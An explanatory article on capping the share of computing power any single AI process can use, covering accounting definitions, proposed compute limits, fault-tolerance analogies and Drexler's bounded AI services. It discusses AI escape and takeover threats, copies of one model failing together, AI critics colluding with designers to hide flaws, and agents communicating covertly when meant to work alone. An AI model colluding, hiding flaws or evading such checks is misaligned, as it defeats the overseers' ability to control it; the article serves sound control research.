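# Capping the share of computing power any single AI process can use as a safety measure

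## What it means to cap one AI process's share of computing power

A share cap on computing power is a proposed AI safety measure under which no single AI process may use more than a set fraction of the computing power of the system it runs in. The aim is to keep any single plan from having most of the system's resources behind it. The proposal is not yet a finished policy. Researchers have proposed fixed ceilings on AI computation and limits on the share of a company's machines that may go to research, and software makers already set spending limits for individual agents. A share cap for each process has elements of all three, and writing one requires a definition of a process.

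### Compute, agents and swarms

Specialists call computing power "compute" and measure it either as a total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or as a rate in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day.

Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay from the Future of Life Institute, that nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model scores well at its task. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. People use token counts as a rough measure of inference compute, rough because a token takes more compute on a large model than on a small one.

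Generating a single answer takes far less computation than training the model. Takayuki Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens of text took about 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), using a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Running the model, known as inference, takes about two operations per weight per token, so a thousand-token answer takes a little under 10¹⁵ FLOP. But inference adds up when a model reasons at length or thousands of copies run at once. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and a since-rescinded US executive order (10²⁶ FLOP) set their thresholds by training compute, even though a model below the threshold might match one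 above it if its operator uses enough compute for inference.

An agent is a running copy of a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, towards a goal. Its operator may give it a token budget, the number of tokens it may use on a task before the software stops it. Several agents often work together. Osogami describes a controller outside the model that breaks a task into subtasks and coordinates the solutions. Such a controller is called an orchestrator, and it can be a plain program or another agent. A swarm is a large group of agents that work in parallel and exchange results.

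### The cap as a formula

Write *Cᵢ* for the compute that process *i* uses, and *C* for the total compute of the system. A share cap with limit *a* requires, for every process,

*Cᵢ* / *C* ≤ *a*

With *a* = 0.01, no process may use more than 1% of the total. The formula does not specify what *i* stands for, what *C* covers, whether both are rates or running sums, or the measurement period.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 identical chips and the cap is 1%. If *C* is the data centre, a process may use 1,000 chips. If *C* is a company with ten such centres, a process may use 10,000 chips, and they could all be in one building. If *C* is a world with ten million such chips, a process may use 100,000, which is the whole data centre, so the cap no longer limits a process that runs only there.

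A cap set as a share also changes with the total. If the owner doubles the data centre, every process's allowance doubles to 2,000 chips, though nobody has shown that the larger process is safe. An absolute cap, meaning a fixed amount or rate of compute, does not change. The ceilings in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* are absolute, at 10²⁷ FLOP behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. For a share cap, *C* should be installed capacity, including idle chips. If *C* counted only the chips in use, a job running alone would take up 100% of the total and break the cap however small it was.

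A company could calculate its total compute use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company keep a database of all its workloads in GPU-hours (hours of work on a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip), listing the user, model and chip type for each. Because chips differ in speed, the company would have to weight the hours before adding them. It could then easily calculate a total for each user, but a total for each family of agents would also require a record of which job started which. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, already treats its compute as one pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). This kind of planning gives the total *C* but not the individual *Cᵢ*.

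The effect of a cap also depends on the period over which use is measured. Take a 1% cap in a data centre with 100,000 chips. If the cap applies to chips in use at each moment, a process can never use more than 1,000 chips, but it can run indefinitely. After a year it will have used 8.76 million chip-hours, as much as the entire data centre provides in just over three and a half days. If the cap applies to total use over a day, the process is allowed 24,000 of the day's 2.4 million chip-hours, and it could use them all by running on every chip for 14 minutes. With a 30-day period, it could use every chip for 7.2 hours. A rule meant to stop any one process from taking over most of the system therefore needs a limit on the number of chips in use at once, or a very short measurement period, and probably a limit on cumulative use as well.

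Commercial AI services already limit both the rate of use and the total. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps each customer's tokens per minute and dollars per month. The company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is within the limit. *Usage limits*, from the French AI developer Mistral, caps tokens per minute and per month. Neither company's limits measure computing power directly. For most models, Anthropic does not count text its servers have stored from earlier requests toward the per-minute limit. In its own example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million.

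### What counts as one process

The narrowest definition of an AI process is a single agent, meaning one running copy. Under this definition, the cap applies only to the compute that copy uses. Compute used by another copy counts toward that other copy's cap, even if the first copy ordered the work.

A process tree includes an agent and every agent and job it started, directly or indirectly. Operating systems already record which program started which. The tree does not include programs connected to it only by messages or shared files. It has to begin at the first agent, because in many data centres one scheduling program starts every job, and a tree that began there would count the whole centre as a single process.

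Training needs a separate rule, because a large training run can occupy most of a data centre and a company that applied a 1% cap to every job could never start one. A cap aimed at agents' plans could exempt the training runs that people launch and count those that an agent launches. Measuring an agent's share over its whole process tree already includes the runs it launches. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites unauthorised training runs by agents as an example of the compute misuse that developers should be able to detect, but it does not recommend capping an agent's share.

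Owner accounting groups together everything that runs for one person or organisation. Anthropic's limits, for example, apply to the customer organisation, however many agents it runs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a related defence that ties each quota to a principal, meaning a person or organisation whose identity the system has checked. Because usage is counted by account, one customer's unrelated projects count as a single process, while a joint project of two customers counts as two.

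All three of these rely on boundaries set in advance, around a copy, a launch or an account, but results pass freely across those boundaries. Osogami points out that an agent may store a result that another agent later retrieves, perhaps without knowing that it came from an earlier run. Several parties may run the same agent on the same task, either together or without knowing about one another, and each extra run raises the chance that one of them succeeds. Agents that keep learning while they work also make it harder to separate inference from training. Osogami takes these complications as reasons to regulate something other than inference compute, while Aguirre's definitions are meant to count compute despite them.

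### The compute causal graph

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define the compute causal graph of an AI output as the set of all digital computations that could have changed that output if their results had been different. An earlier computation with a physical path to the output is included unless there is a clear reason to think the two are independent. The graph covers inference, the training of the model and the preparation of the data. If another AI model produced one of the inputs, the graph also includes the computations behind that input, and so on backwards.

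Output compute is the total compute in that graph, the training of every network involved included. A model that learned from the output of a larger one carries the larger model's training as well as its own. The inference compute rate is the speed at which output compute grows from one output to the next. If *Oₙ* is the output compute of the *n*th output and *tₙ* the time at which it appears, the rate is

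(*Oₙ₊₁* − *Oₙ*) / (*tₙ₊₁* − *tₙ*)

For a single network that answers at a steady pace, this comes to roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it.

Aguirre stops the backward count where a human has significantly changed the input. Aguirre also excludes failed attempts when people made the choice, so if a laboratory trains several models and its staff discard all but one, only the compute for the model they keep counts. Both rules depend on human judgement, but neither specifies how much is enough. Rewriting an agent's report before handing it to another agent would presumably stop the count, while skimming and forwarding it presumably would not, but much ordinary office work falls between these two cases.

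A cutoff date serves the same purpose and leaves less room for argument. One proposal for rules on large training runs counts every computation in a run's causal history back to September 2021, including the computation used to train the base model and any models that wrote training data. Developers need not account further for data they can prove existed before then, presumably because AI systems had produced so little of it. The proposal also standardises the operation, counting a multiplication of 4-bit numbers as 0.7 of a standard FLOP and one of 64-bit numbers as 1.33. Its limits on the causal graph are fixed amounts, like Aguirre's, and neither proposal caps the share of computing power that a causal graph can use.

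### The same data centre under four definitions

The table applies the four definitions to four cases, using the earlier example of 100,000 chips with a 1% cap on the chips in use at any moment.

| Case | Share of chips | One agent | Process tree | One owner | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on 1,200 chips | 1.2% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An agent that starts 50 helpers of 100 chips each | 5% | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
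| 20 separately launched agents of 500 chips each that read each other's results | 10% | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked if one owner runs three or more | Blocked |
| 30 unrelated agents of 50 chips each, all for one hospital group | 1.5% | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed, unless read strictly |

The example of the fifty helpers is ordinary, since orchestrators work this way. A cap on single agents would allow every helper, because each is 900 chips below the limit. Causal accounting counts the helpers together because they report back to the parent, so the parent's final output depends on 5,000 chips of work. If they had acted on their instructions without reporting back, each action would have depended only on the parent and one helper, and the causal count would have been small. The causal graph can therefore miss compute that the tree would count, because it measures the compute that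 flows into one output, and a plan can be spread across many outputs.

A process tree does not group the twenty agents together, because none of them started another. Each agent runs on 500 chips, but its answers draw on the work of the other nineteen, so the compute behind its successive answers grows at the rate of 10,000 chips. It is debatable whether this makes them one process in the sense that matters for safety. Twenty research groups that read each other's papers are not usually considered a single actor, even though much of what they achieve comes from that reading.

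Causal accounting also has the opposite fault, because a strict reading merges nearly everything. Suppose one customer asks a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B for a recipe and another asks it to check a contract. Each answer takes under 10¹⁵ FLOP to produce but also counts the same 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about fifty billion times as much. By this measure the two answers are almost entirely the same computation. An absolute ceiling still works despite the overlap, because nobody has to add the output compute of one answer to that of another. But the overlap makes a share cap unworkable, because the shares add up to far more than 100%. If *C* includes the training run, every process may also be over its 1% before it has done anything.

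Aguirre's inference compute rate removes much of the problem, because the same training contributes to two successive outputs and cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. But compute can still be counted through the web. An agent that searches the internet reads pages that other agents wrote an hour earlier, and under the rule for doubtful cases their compute counts as its own. Agents run by two strangers would gradually come to count as one process if they consulted the same constantly updated site. A usable version would need another cut-off, perhaps one that counts only results that agents pass to each other directly, or only influence above some size. Each such cut-off reintroduces the kind of boundary that causal accounting was meant to avoid.

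### Whether anyone has adopted such a cap

As of December 2026, no laboratory, law or technical standard appears to cap the share of computing power an individual AI process can use. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP rule applies to training, and crossing the threshold triggers duties such as technical documentation rather than a ban. As recently as 2025, Keep the Future Human called for a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to codify even how to count a model's compute.

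The limits that AI companies publish serve other purposes. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent misuse, manage capacity and share resources fairly among customers. A customer can subdivide its allowance, and in Anthropic's example an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one of its workspaces to 30,000. That is 75% of the allowance, but the workspace limit is a fixed number and would not rise with the organisation's. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an internal system that tracks every research inference workload and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system stops jobs, and OpenAI does not present it as a way to ration them. The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists four safeguards: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

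Outside the AI companies, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) advises operators to limit an agent's processes, memory and compute time, again in fixed amounts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes coordinating such budgets across many agents and tools as an open problem.

In the debate over slowing AI development, percentages of compute apply to what it is used for, not to individual processes. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. In the blog version of their own plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a 15% cap on capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. Forum posts now shorten this to "compute cap",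 as elifland and romeo (2026) do in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. The term is easy to confuse with a cap on processes, but a company could comply with the 15% cap and still give the whole allowance to one swarm.

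## The case for a cap: dangerous plans need a lot of computing power

The idea of limiting an AI's hardware to make it safer predates the agents and swarms it might now apply to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it stunting. Bostrom asked how people who build a machine more capable than themselves could keep it working in their interest. They could try to give it the right motives or limit what it can do, which Bostrom called capability control.

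John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes stunting an AI alongside boxing it off from the world, giving it incentives to cooperate, and setting tripwires that shut it down. Developers stunt an AI by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or restricting its data. Bostrom thought that an AI stunted too little could overcome the handicap, while stunting it too much would leave developers with an ordinary piece of software. He also thought that developers had to impose any such limit before the AI became superintelligent, since afterwards it might be too late.

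*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, compares capability control to slowing down AI research. Both buy time, but a less careful developer's unrestricted AI may overtake the restricted one. The guide also says the restricted AI might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed holding a general AI to roughly human level by limiting its operations per second, working memory and storage. For the brain's speed, they cite Bostrom's estimate of at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, about the combined speed of 100 modern AI chips. They also cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of about 10¹⁴, which is a thousand times lower, so "human level" is only a rough guide to where the limit should go. They considered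 more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the AI could then keep a copy of Wikipedia. By comparison, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy conceded that limiting operations is not enough. Evolution did not necessarily give the brain efficient algorithms, so a better-designed AI might do more with the same number of operations. Limiting the AI's own hardware also does little if it can buy computing power online. They therefore also wanted software restrictions, including a ban on the AI rewriting its own code, and an interface showing human supervisors how much computing power each task had used. A cap on each process would need a similar record of computing power used.

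### The argument as a series of premises

The case for a share cap today runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent plans by searching a vast number of possible actions, and a search with more compute generally finds better plans.
2. Plans that could take control away from people are especially demanding, because they require great skill at things like deception and cyberattacks.
3. Limiting the compute behind a plan therefore makes the most dangerous plans less likely to succeed.
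4. People cannot supervise a system that works much faster than they do or has more agents than they can follow.
5. If every process is limited to a small share of the compute, the rest of the system outweighs any one plan.
6. Separate processes rarely go wrong together, so a dangerous coalition is unlikely.

Nobody has proposed this whole chain of reasoning. The claims about planning and danger come from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Aguirre argues for limits on the total amount and speed of computation, while Davenport argues for a limit on the number of agents in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). The idea that the rest of the system should outweigh each plan most closely parallels work in distributed computing, the study of how groups of computers can work together when some are faulty.

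### Why danger might grow with compute

Bengio and colleagues treat planning as an optimisation problem, in which the agent looks for the strategy most likely to achieve its goal. The agent will rarely find the best strategy, but more resources usually get it closer. They point to the past decade, when larger networks, more data and more inference compute consistently made AI systems more capable.

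They give two reasons why this makes agents more dangerous. An AI needs certain skills to escape human control, so greater capability makes an escape more likely. Some capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots, would also make an escape more damaging. They also say that more compute can magnify a small ambiguity in an AI's safety instructions, presumably because a stronger search is more likely to find the loophole. A rogue AI could also run as many copies of itself as its computing resources allowed.

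The central claim, that "more dangerous AI plans require more compute", is a premise supported by reasoning about capabilities, not by measurements of how much compute different kinds of harmful plans require. Much of the cited evidence also concerns training. For example, some of the cited experiments found that models trained with more compute were more prone to misalignment and deception, but a cap on running agents would not change a model that has already been trained.

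They also observe that an agent doesn't need the best plan, because several will usually be good enough. A cap won't prevent a harmful plan that needs less compute than the cap allows, and even a large cut in compute may weaken a planner only slightly. For example, a chess program that examines every possible sequence of moves, with about 30 legal moves in each position, needs 30 times the compute to look one move further ahead. With only 1% of its former compute, it would lose less than two moves of depth. Real agents don't search this crudely, so experiments with different token budgets are a better guide to how much a cut would weaken them.

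Bengio and colleagues want developers to build a Scientist AI, their term for a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to become safer with more compute, and they do not propose a cap.

### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre wants governments to cap the total computation used to produce any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the rate of computation at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, to keep it from operating too quickly. To explain the danger of speed, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster. With the right staff and procedures, an executive can understand a large company in broad terms, but probably not at that speed.

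The limit on the rate prevents a developer from training a model within the total and then running it on a million chips. The total also needs a limit because a slower system could otherwise keep building on its own results indefinitely. An agent doing this at the full permitted rate would use 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, even if the computation used to train it were not counted.

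Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200s, so the full limit would be 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. But the B200 count is right only if each chip performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, which it can do only with very low-precision numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, which Aguirre adopts as the standard, a B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the limit is closer to 44,000 B200s. Chips rarely run at peak speed, so a real cluster could be somewhat larger before it reached the limit.

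How much an AI could do within this limit depends on how it works. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed, so the limit would allow at least 10,000 such models to run at once. But OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. By Aguirre's estimate, a person takes 10 to 100 seconds to solve one, so o3 would have needed around 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the whole limit, to match that speed.

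Aguirre accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit less effective over time. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, five years from now 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what takes nearly 100 times as much today. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits for this reason, or raise them if developers could show that doing so was safe.

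Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes a much lower ceiling on training of 10²⁴ FLOP, one fortieth of the estimated compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Only one international research institution could exceed it. Unlike a share cap, which would spread compute among many processes, this proposal would deliberately concentrate the largest computations in one place, under the control of many governments.

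### Permission to run a large cluster

Under Aguirre's licensing scheme, the United States would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to build controls into their hardware and its software. The US, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips would eventually report their use directly to that agency.

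The strictest controls would apply to clusters of chips with high-speed connections that can together perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A remote "governor" would receive data on each cluster's use and requests for more computation. It could license a fixed amount at a time, and the cluster would need a new licence once it had used that amount. If the amounts were small, the governor could shut down a model by withholding the next licence. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret cryptographic key stored on the chip. Several governors might have to approve each licence. The chips could also carry a list of the chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster.

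By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, though Keep the Future Human allows other arrangements. Aguirre expects the oversight to require only usage data, not access to the models or the data they process, but he still expects privacy objections.

A licence for a cluster is not enough to enforce a share cap, because it does not show how the agents on the cluster divide the compute. One agent might use all of it, or a hundred might use 1% each. Aguirre would eventually require every model output to carry a cryptographic certificate of the total compute used to produce it and the rate at which the system ran. That is much closer to the record a per-process cap would need.

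### Davenport's limit on the size of swarms

Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents and does not oppose them in general, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of them. Davenport thinks agents need a human in the loop to behave well and accurately, and that this arrangement works only for a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more agents than that, neither one person nor a team could keep track of everything they were doing.

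A company could not solve this just by hiring more supervisors. One person for every nine agents would be expensive but possible, but supervisors must also follow what the agents do together, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, whereas 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but someone has to find out which ones do.

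Davenport cites work by Google DeepMind researchers who would have agents monitor one another, though they admit that how to do this is an important unsolved problem. Davenport would rely on people instead. The figure of ten is a judgement based on experience rather than an experiment, and a ban at that level would prevent valuable work. One of Davenport's own examples is the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

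Limiting the number of agents also differs from limiting their compute. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, nine agents using 10,000 chips each would satisfy Davenport's rule while using 90% of the chips, but fifty agents using 20 chips each would break it while using only 1%. Davenport is concerned with whether people can follow what is happening, so even a strict compute cap would not address that concern unless there were also few agents.

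### Why someone might prefer a share

If each chip in that data centre performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the whole building runs at exactly Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰. A single agent could therefore use every chip in it. Under a 1% share cap, the agent could use 1,000 chips, and the other 99,000 would be available for other work. In general, with a cap of *a*, the ratio of the remaining compute to that of the largest process is at least

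(1 − *a*) / *a*

which is 99 to 1 for a 1% cap. An absolute limit gives no fixed ratio. With Aguirre's limit, the rest of the system would have nothing left in this data centre and a 9-to-1 advantage in one ten times as large. The share cap keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 in both, although the process's allowance grows with the building.

Relative computing power matters if safety depends on a contest between an AI carrying out a plan and whatever might stop it. Bengio and colleagues argue that peace between two parties is stable when each could destroy the other, but that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally ended badly for the weaker side. They infer that people should avoid becoming the weaker side in a conflict with AI. The same reasoning, applied within a data centre, would favour keeping every agent much weaker than the systems that check its work.

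But 99 to 1 overstates the advantage, because most of the remaining chips will be doing other work, such as answering customers' questions, rather than looking for dangerous plans. If the company devotes 5% of its compute to monitoring, the ratio is 5 to 1. Even a large advantage may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending, as when an agent needs to find only one weakness to break into a system and the defenders have to find and fix them all.

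### One third and one half

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how many bad participants a system can tolerate. These results are only an analogy here, because they concern computers that follow an agreed procedure, not agents with plans. But they show what a system can guarantee when bad participants make up only a small share of it.

In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied how computers can agree on a value when some of them are faulty in the worst possible way and may send different lies to different recipients. This became known as Byzantine agreement. They proved that the honest computers can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all the computers are faulty. With *n* computers and *f* faulty ones, the condition is

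*n* > 3*f*

Three computers cannot reliably agree on an instruction if one of them is faulty and may send false messages. Suppose A sends an instruction to B and C, which must both do the same thing if they are working correctly. B receives "go" from A, but C reports that it received "stop". B cannot tell whether A sent two different instructions or C's report is false. B has to follow what A sent it in case C is faulty, and C has to do the same in case B is. If A is the faulty one, B and C end up doing different things. With a fourth computer, the working ones can compare enough reports to settle on the same instruction. Systems can tolerate more faults than the one-third limit allows if messages arrive on time and carry signatures that nobody can forge.

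Bitcoin, the digital currency, is a closer parallel because it gives weight to computing power and not to the number of participants. Its pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, assumed in 2008 that honest participants would control most of the computing power. They compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and each one's chance of adding the next block is proportional to its compute. If an attacker with a share *q* of the compute is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

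(*q* / (1 − *q*))*ᶻ*

as long as *q* is below one half. An attacker with 1% of the compute who is six blocks behind has about one chance in a trillion. With 34%, the chance is about 2%, and with half or more, success is certain given enough time.

Under a 1% cap, 33 processes can control at most 33% of the compute, so at least 34 must cooperate to pass the one-third threshold. For a cap of *a* and a threshold of *t*, the minimum number of processes is *t*/*a* rounded down, plus one.

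| Cap on each process | Fewest processes needed to pass one third | Fewest processes needed to pass one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 5% | 7 | 11 |
| 1% | 34 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 334 | 501 |

These are minimums, and processes that used less than their full allowance would need more partners. The figures also hold only if the system can tell processes apart, which false identities could prevent.

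Agents in an ordinary data centre don't vote on actions, so a group gains no special power when its share of the computing power reaches 34%. One agent with 1% could still steal a file or damage a database. The thresholds would matter more if the operator built a system around them, for example by requiring more than two thirds of 100 equally weighted checking processes to approve every major action. A coalition would then need 34 votes to block an action and 67 to approve one by itself.

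### Copies that fail together

The one-third theorem guarantees agreement if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty, whatever causes the faults. It does not establish how likely that condition is to hold. To conclude that a capped system is safe, someone must also show that a third of its processes are unlikely to go wrong at once. The usual argument is that processes fail independently.

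Suppose 100 processes each use 1% of the compute, and each has a 10% chance of turning against its operators. If the failures are independent, the chance that 34 or more turn at the same time, and so together hold over a third of the compute, is less than one in ten billion. If instead all 100 are copies of one model and the fault is in the model itself, either all of them have it or none do, so the chance is 10%.

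A smaller cap does not protect against a fault that all the processes share. Lowering the cap from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of processes needed for a dangerous coalition from 34 to 334, but if they are all copies of the same faulty model, they may all behave the same way. If there is a 2% chance of a fault that makes every copy dangerous, the chance of a dangerous coalition is at least 2%, however small the cap.

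If 34 agents had the same fault, each might do something harmful without coordinating with the others. But copies have the same weights, so they may reach the same conclusion without exchanging messages. They may also find ways to communicate. Davenport notes that some OpenAI agents did so when they were supposed to be working individually.

An operator could run several different models to make shared faults less likely. Software engineers have tried something similar by having separate teams write programs for the same task. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 such programs. Different programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

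## The case for dividing the work: many bounded AI services

A rival proposal also involves running different models side by side, but it focuses more on each system's job than on its size. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could get the benefits of a superintelligent machine from a large collection of separate services. One service would translate documents, another would design circuits, and another would check the designs for faults. Some services would build new ones for jobs that no existing service can do. Drexler calls the collection comprehensive AI services. It has general intelligence in that it can do any task or develop something that can, but no single service needs an aim beyond its current job.

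### Why it matters that a task ends

Bostrom and others expect agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to play the best possible game of chess turns every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler accepts the argument for goals with no limit in scope or time, but thinks nearly all practical tasks have such a limit. A translation service finishes when it has translated the sentence, so extra hardware next year is no use to it. It may need knowledge of chemistry and history to translate well, but that knowledge doesn't make its task larger.

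Minsky's example also shows that a narrow subject isn't enough to limit a task. Playing "the best possible game" of chess could take unlimited effort, so the task also needs limits on time and hardware, as in "find the best move you can in ten seconds on this machine."

Drexler therefore wants developers to count compute as a cost when they train and select a service. The report describes this in words, but a simple version of the score would be

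score = value of the result − (*p* × compute used) − cost of side effects

where *p* is the price of compute. Skills that don't help with the task take compute to train and run, so developers who select for this score will tend to squeeze them out. The price need not match the electricity bill, and developers can set it higher to discourage planning that has nothing to do with the task.

Suppose a design service gains 10 points each time it doubles its compute and loses 1 point for every 100 chip-hours it uses. Going from 500 to 1,000 chip-hours would gain 10 points and lose 5, which is worthwhile. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 would gain 10 and lose 20, so a well-trained service would stop before reaching 4,000. With a cap of 10,000 chip-hours and no penalty for compute use, it would have no reason to stop short of 10,000.

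A hard cap still limits a service whatever its aim, whereas a penalty on computing use shapes the service during training, and a service that came out of training with some other aim might ignore it. Drexler's argument also rules out only those activities that both use a lot of computing power and are irrelevant to the task, so a harmful activity that uses little could survive. Making each service efficient doesn't limit the total either. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, an update from 2023, Drexler observes that more capable models attract more demand, so more copies run and use more resources between them.

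### One device, from request to prototype

The 2019 report uses engineering design as an example of how services could divide up planning. Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), divides any large project into proposing plans, choosing among them, carrying them out and overseeing the work. Together they suggest roughly the following procedure for designing a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. The pump and its budgets are invented for illustration.

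1. A conversational service asks the hospital's engineers what they need and writes a plain description.
2. A second service turns the description into a specification, with figures for flow rate, battery life and price. The engineers correct it and sign it off.
3. Three design services, built on different models, each get the specification, a parts catalogue and 500 chip-hours. They generate designs, simulate them, discard the worst and try again. When the 500 chip-hours run out, each hands over its best design or reports that it has none.
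4. Several critics get 200 chip-hours each to find faults. One looks for ways the pump could deliver an overdose, another for parts that will wear out.
5. The engineers see a few designs with their costs and risks. They choose one, ask for changes or drop the project.
6. Separate agents order the parts, direct the assembly of a prototype and run the bench tests. The purchasing agent can spend $5,000 with listed suppliers and cannot alter the design.
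7. A monitoring service compares spending and test results with the plan and reports to the engineers, who revise the plan if the tests go badly.

In the 2025 essay, Drexler asks for results on budget and on schedule. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of a two-year series of essays, describes bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets. He doesn't insist on a hard stop at the end of each step. The strictest way to enforce a budget is to cut the service off when it runs out, and a person could always grant more.

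The compute budget and the division of roles address different failures. The budget stops a design service that searches endlessly or starts on something unrelated. But designing a pump with a hidden flaw may take no more compute than designing a sound one, so the critics and bench tests have to find the flaw. The division of roles also separates planning from the power to act. A design service holds a complete plan for the pump, but it can't approve the plan or buy anything.

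A share cap would hardly affect any of these services. If a design service spreads its 500 chip-hours over a day, it uses about 21 chips, or 0.02% of the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples. But an orchestrator running 200 of them at once would use about 4.2%, which would exceed a 1% cap on process trees even though each agent stayed within a 1% cap on single agents.

### Why collusion might be fragile

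The critics are useful only if they report what they find. If the designers and critics cooperate in secret, the engineers could approve a dangerous design with full confidence in it. Drexler thinks that developers can readily prevent this, and that many of the necessary measures are good practice anyway. The 2019 report gives five conditions that make collusion harder, and Drexler added the restriction on communication in 2025:

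- There are many participants. A conspiracy has to include everyone who could expose it. If each of ten services had an independent 90% chance of joining, all ten would join about 35% of the time. With fifty, the chance falls to about 0.5%.
- A single defector can spoil the plan. Large numbers help only if the collusion has to be complete. If the engineers investigate every fault that any critic reports, 49 silent critics out of 50 can't protect a bad design. If the engineers go by majority vote, 26 can.
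- The participants differ. The figures of 35% and 0.5% assume independence, which copies of one model would not have. Drexler would give the services different histories and opposing aims, so that a critic, for example, scores points by exposing designers.
- Communication runs through a few narrow channels. A critic needs the design and the specification, and has no need to exchange messages with the designer. Nor can a service pass on information that it never had, however cleverly it hides its messages.
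- Each decision stands alone, and the participants see little of what the others do. This removes the chance to reward a loyal partner or punish a disloyal one.
- The participants do not share knowledge of the situation. A critic that doesn't know who made a design, who else is reviewing it or whether the case is a test can't count on the others to keep quiet.

Elementary game theory explains why repetition matters. Suppose two services review each other's work. If both keep quiet about faults, each gets 3 points, and if both report them, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, reporting always pays better. But if they expect to meet again, each can threaten to report the other forever after a betrayal. Keeping quiet then pays if the chance of another round is at least

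(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

The threat works only if a service remembers the betrayal. Drexler would use fixed models that start each problem with no memory of earlier ones, so they could not carry out the threat.

Neither the 2019 report nor the 2025 essay tests this design argument by experiment. The argument mainly concerns systems that answer questions, which Drexler, following Bostrom, calls oracles, and it assumes that developers control the information these systems receive. Agents that browse the web, share files and keep long memories meet fewer of the argument's conditions, and some have already communicated when their operators meant them to work alone.

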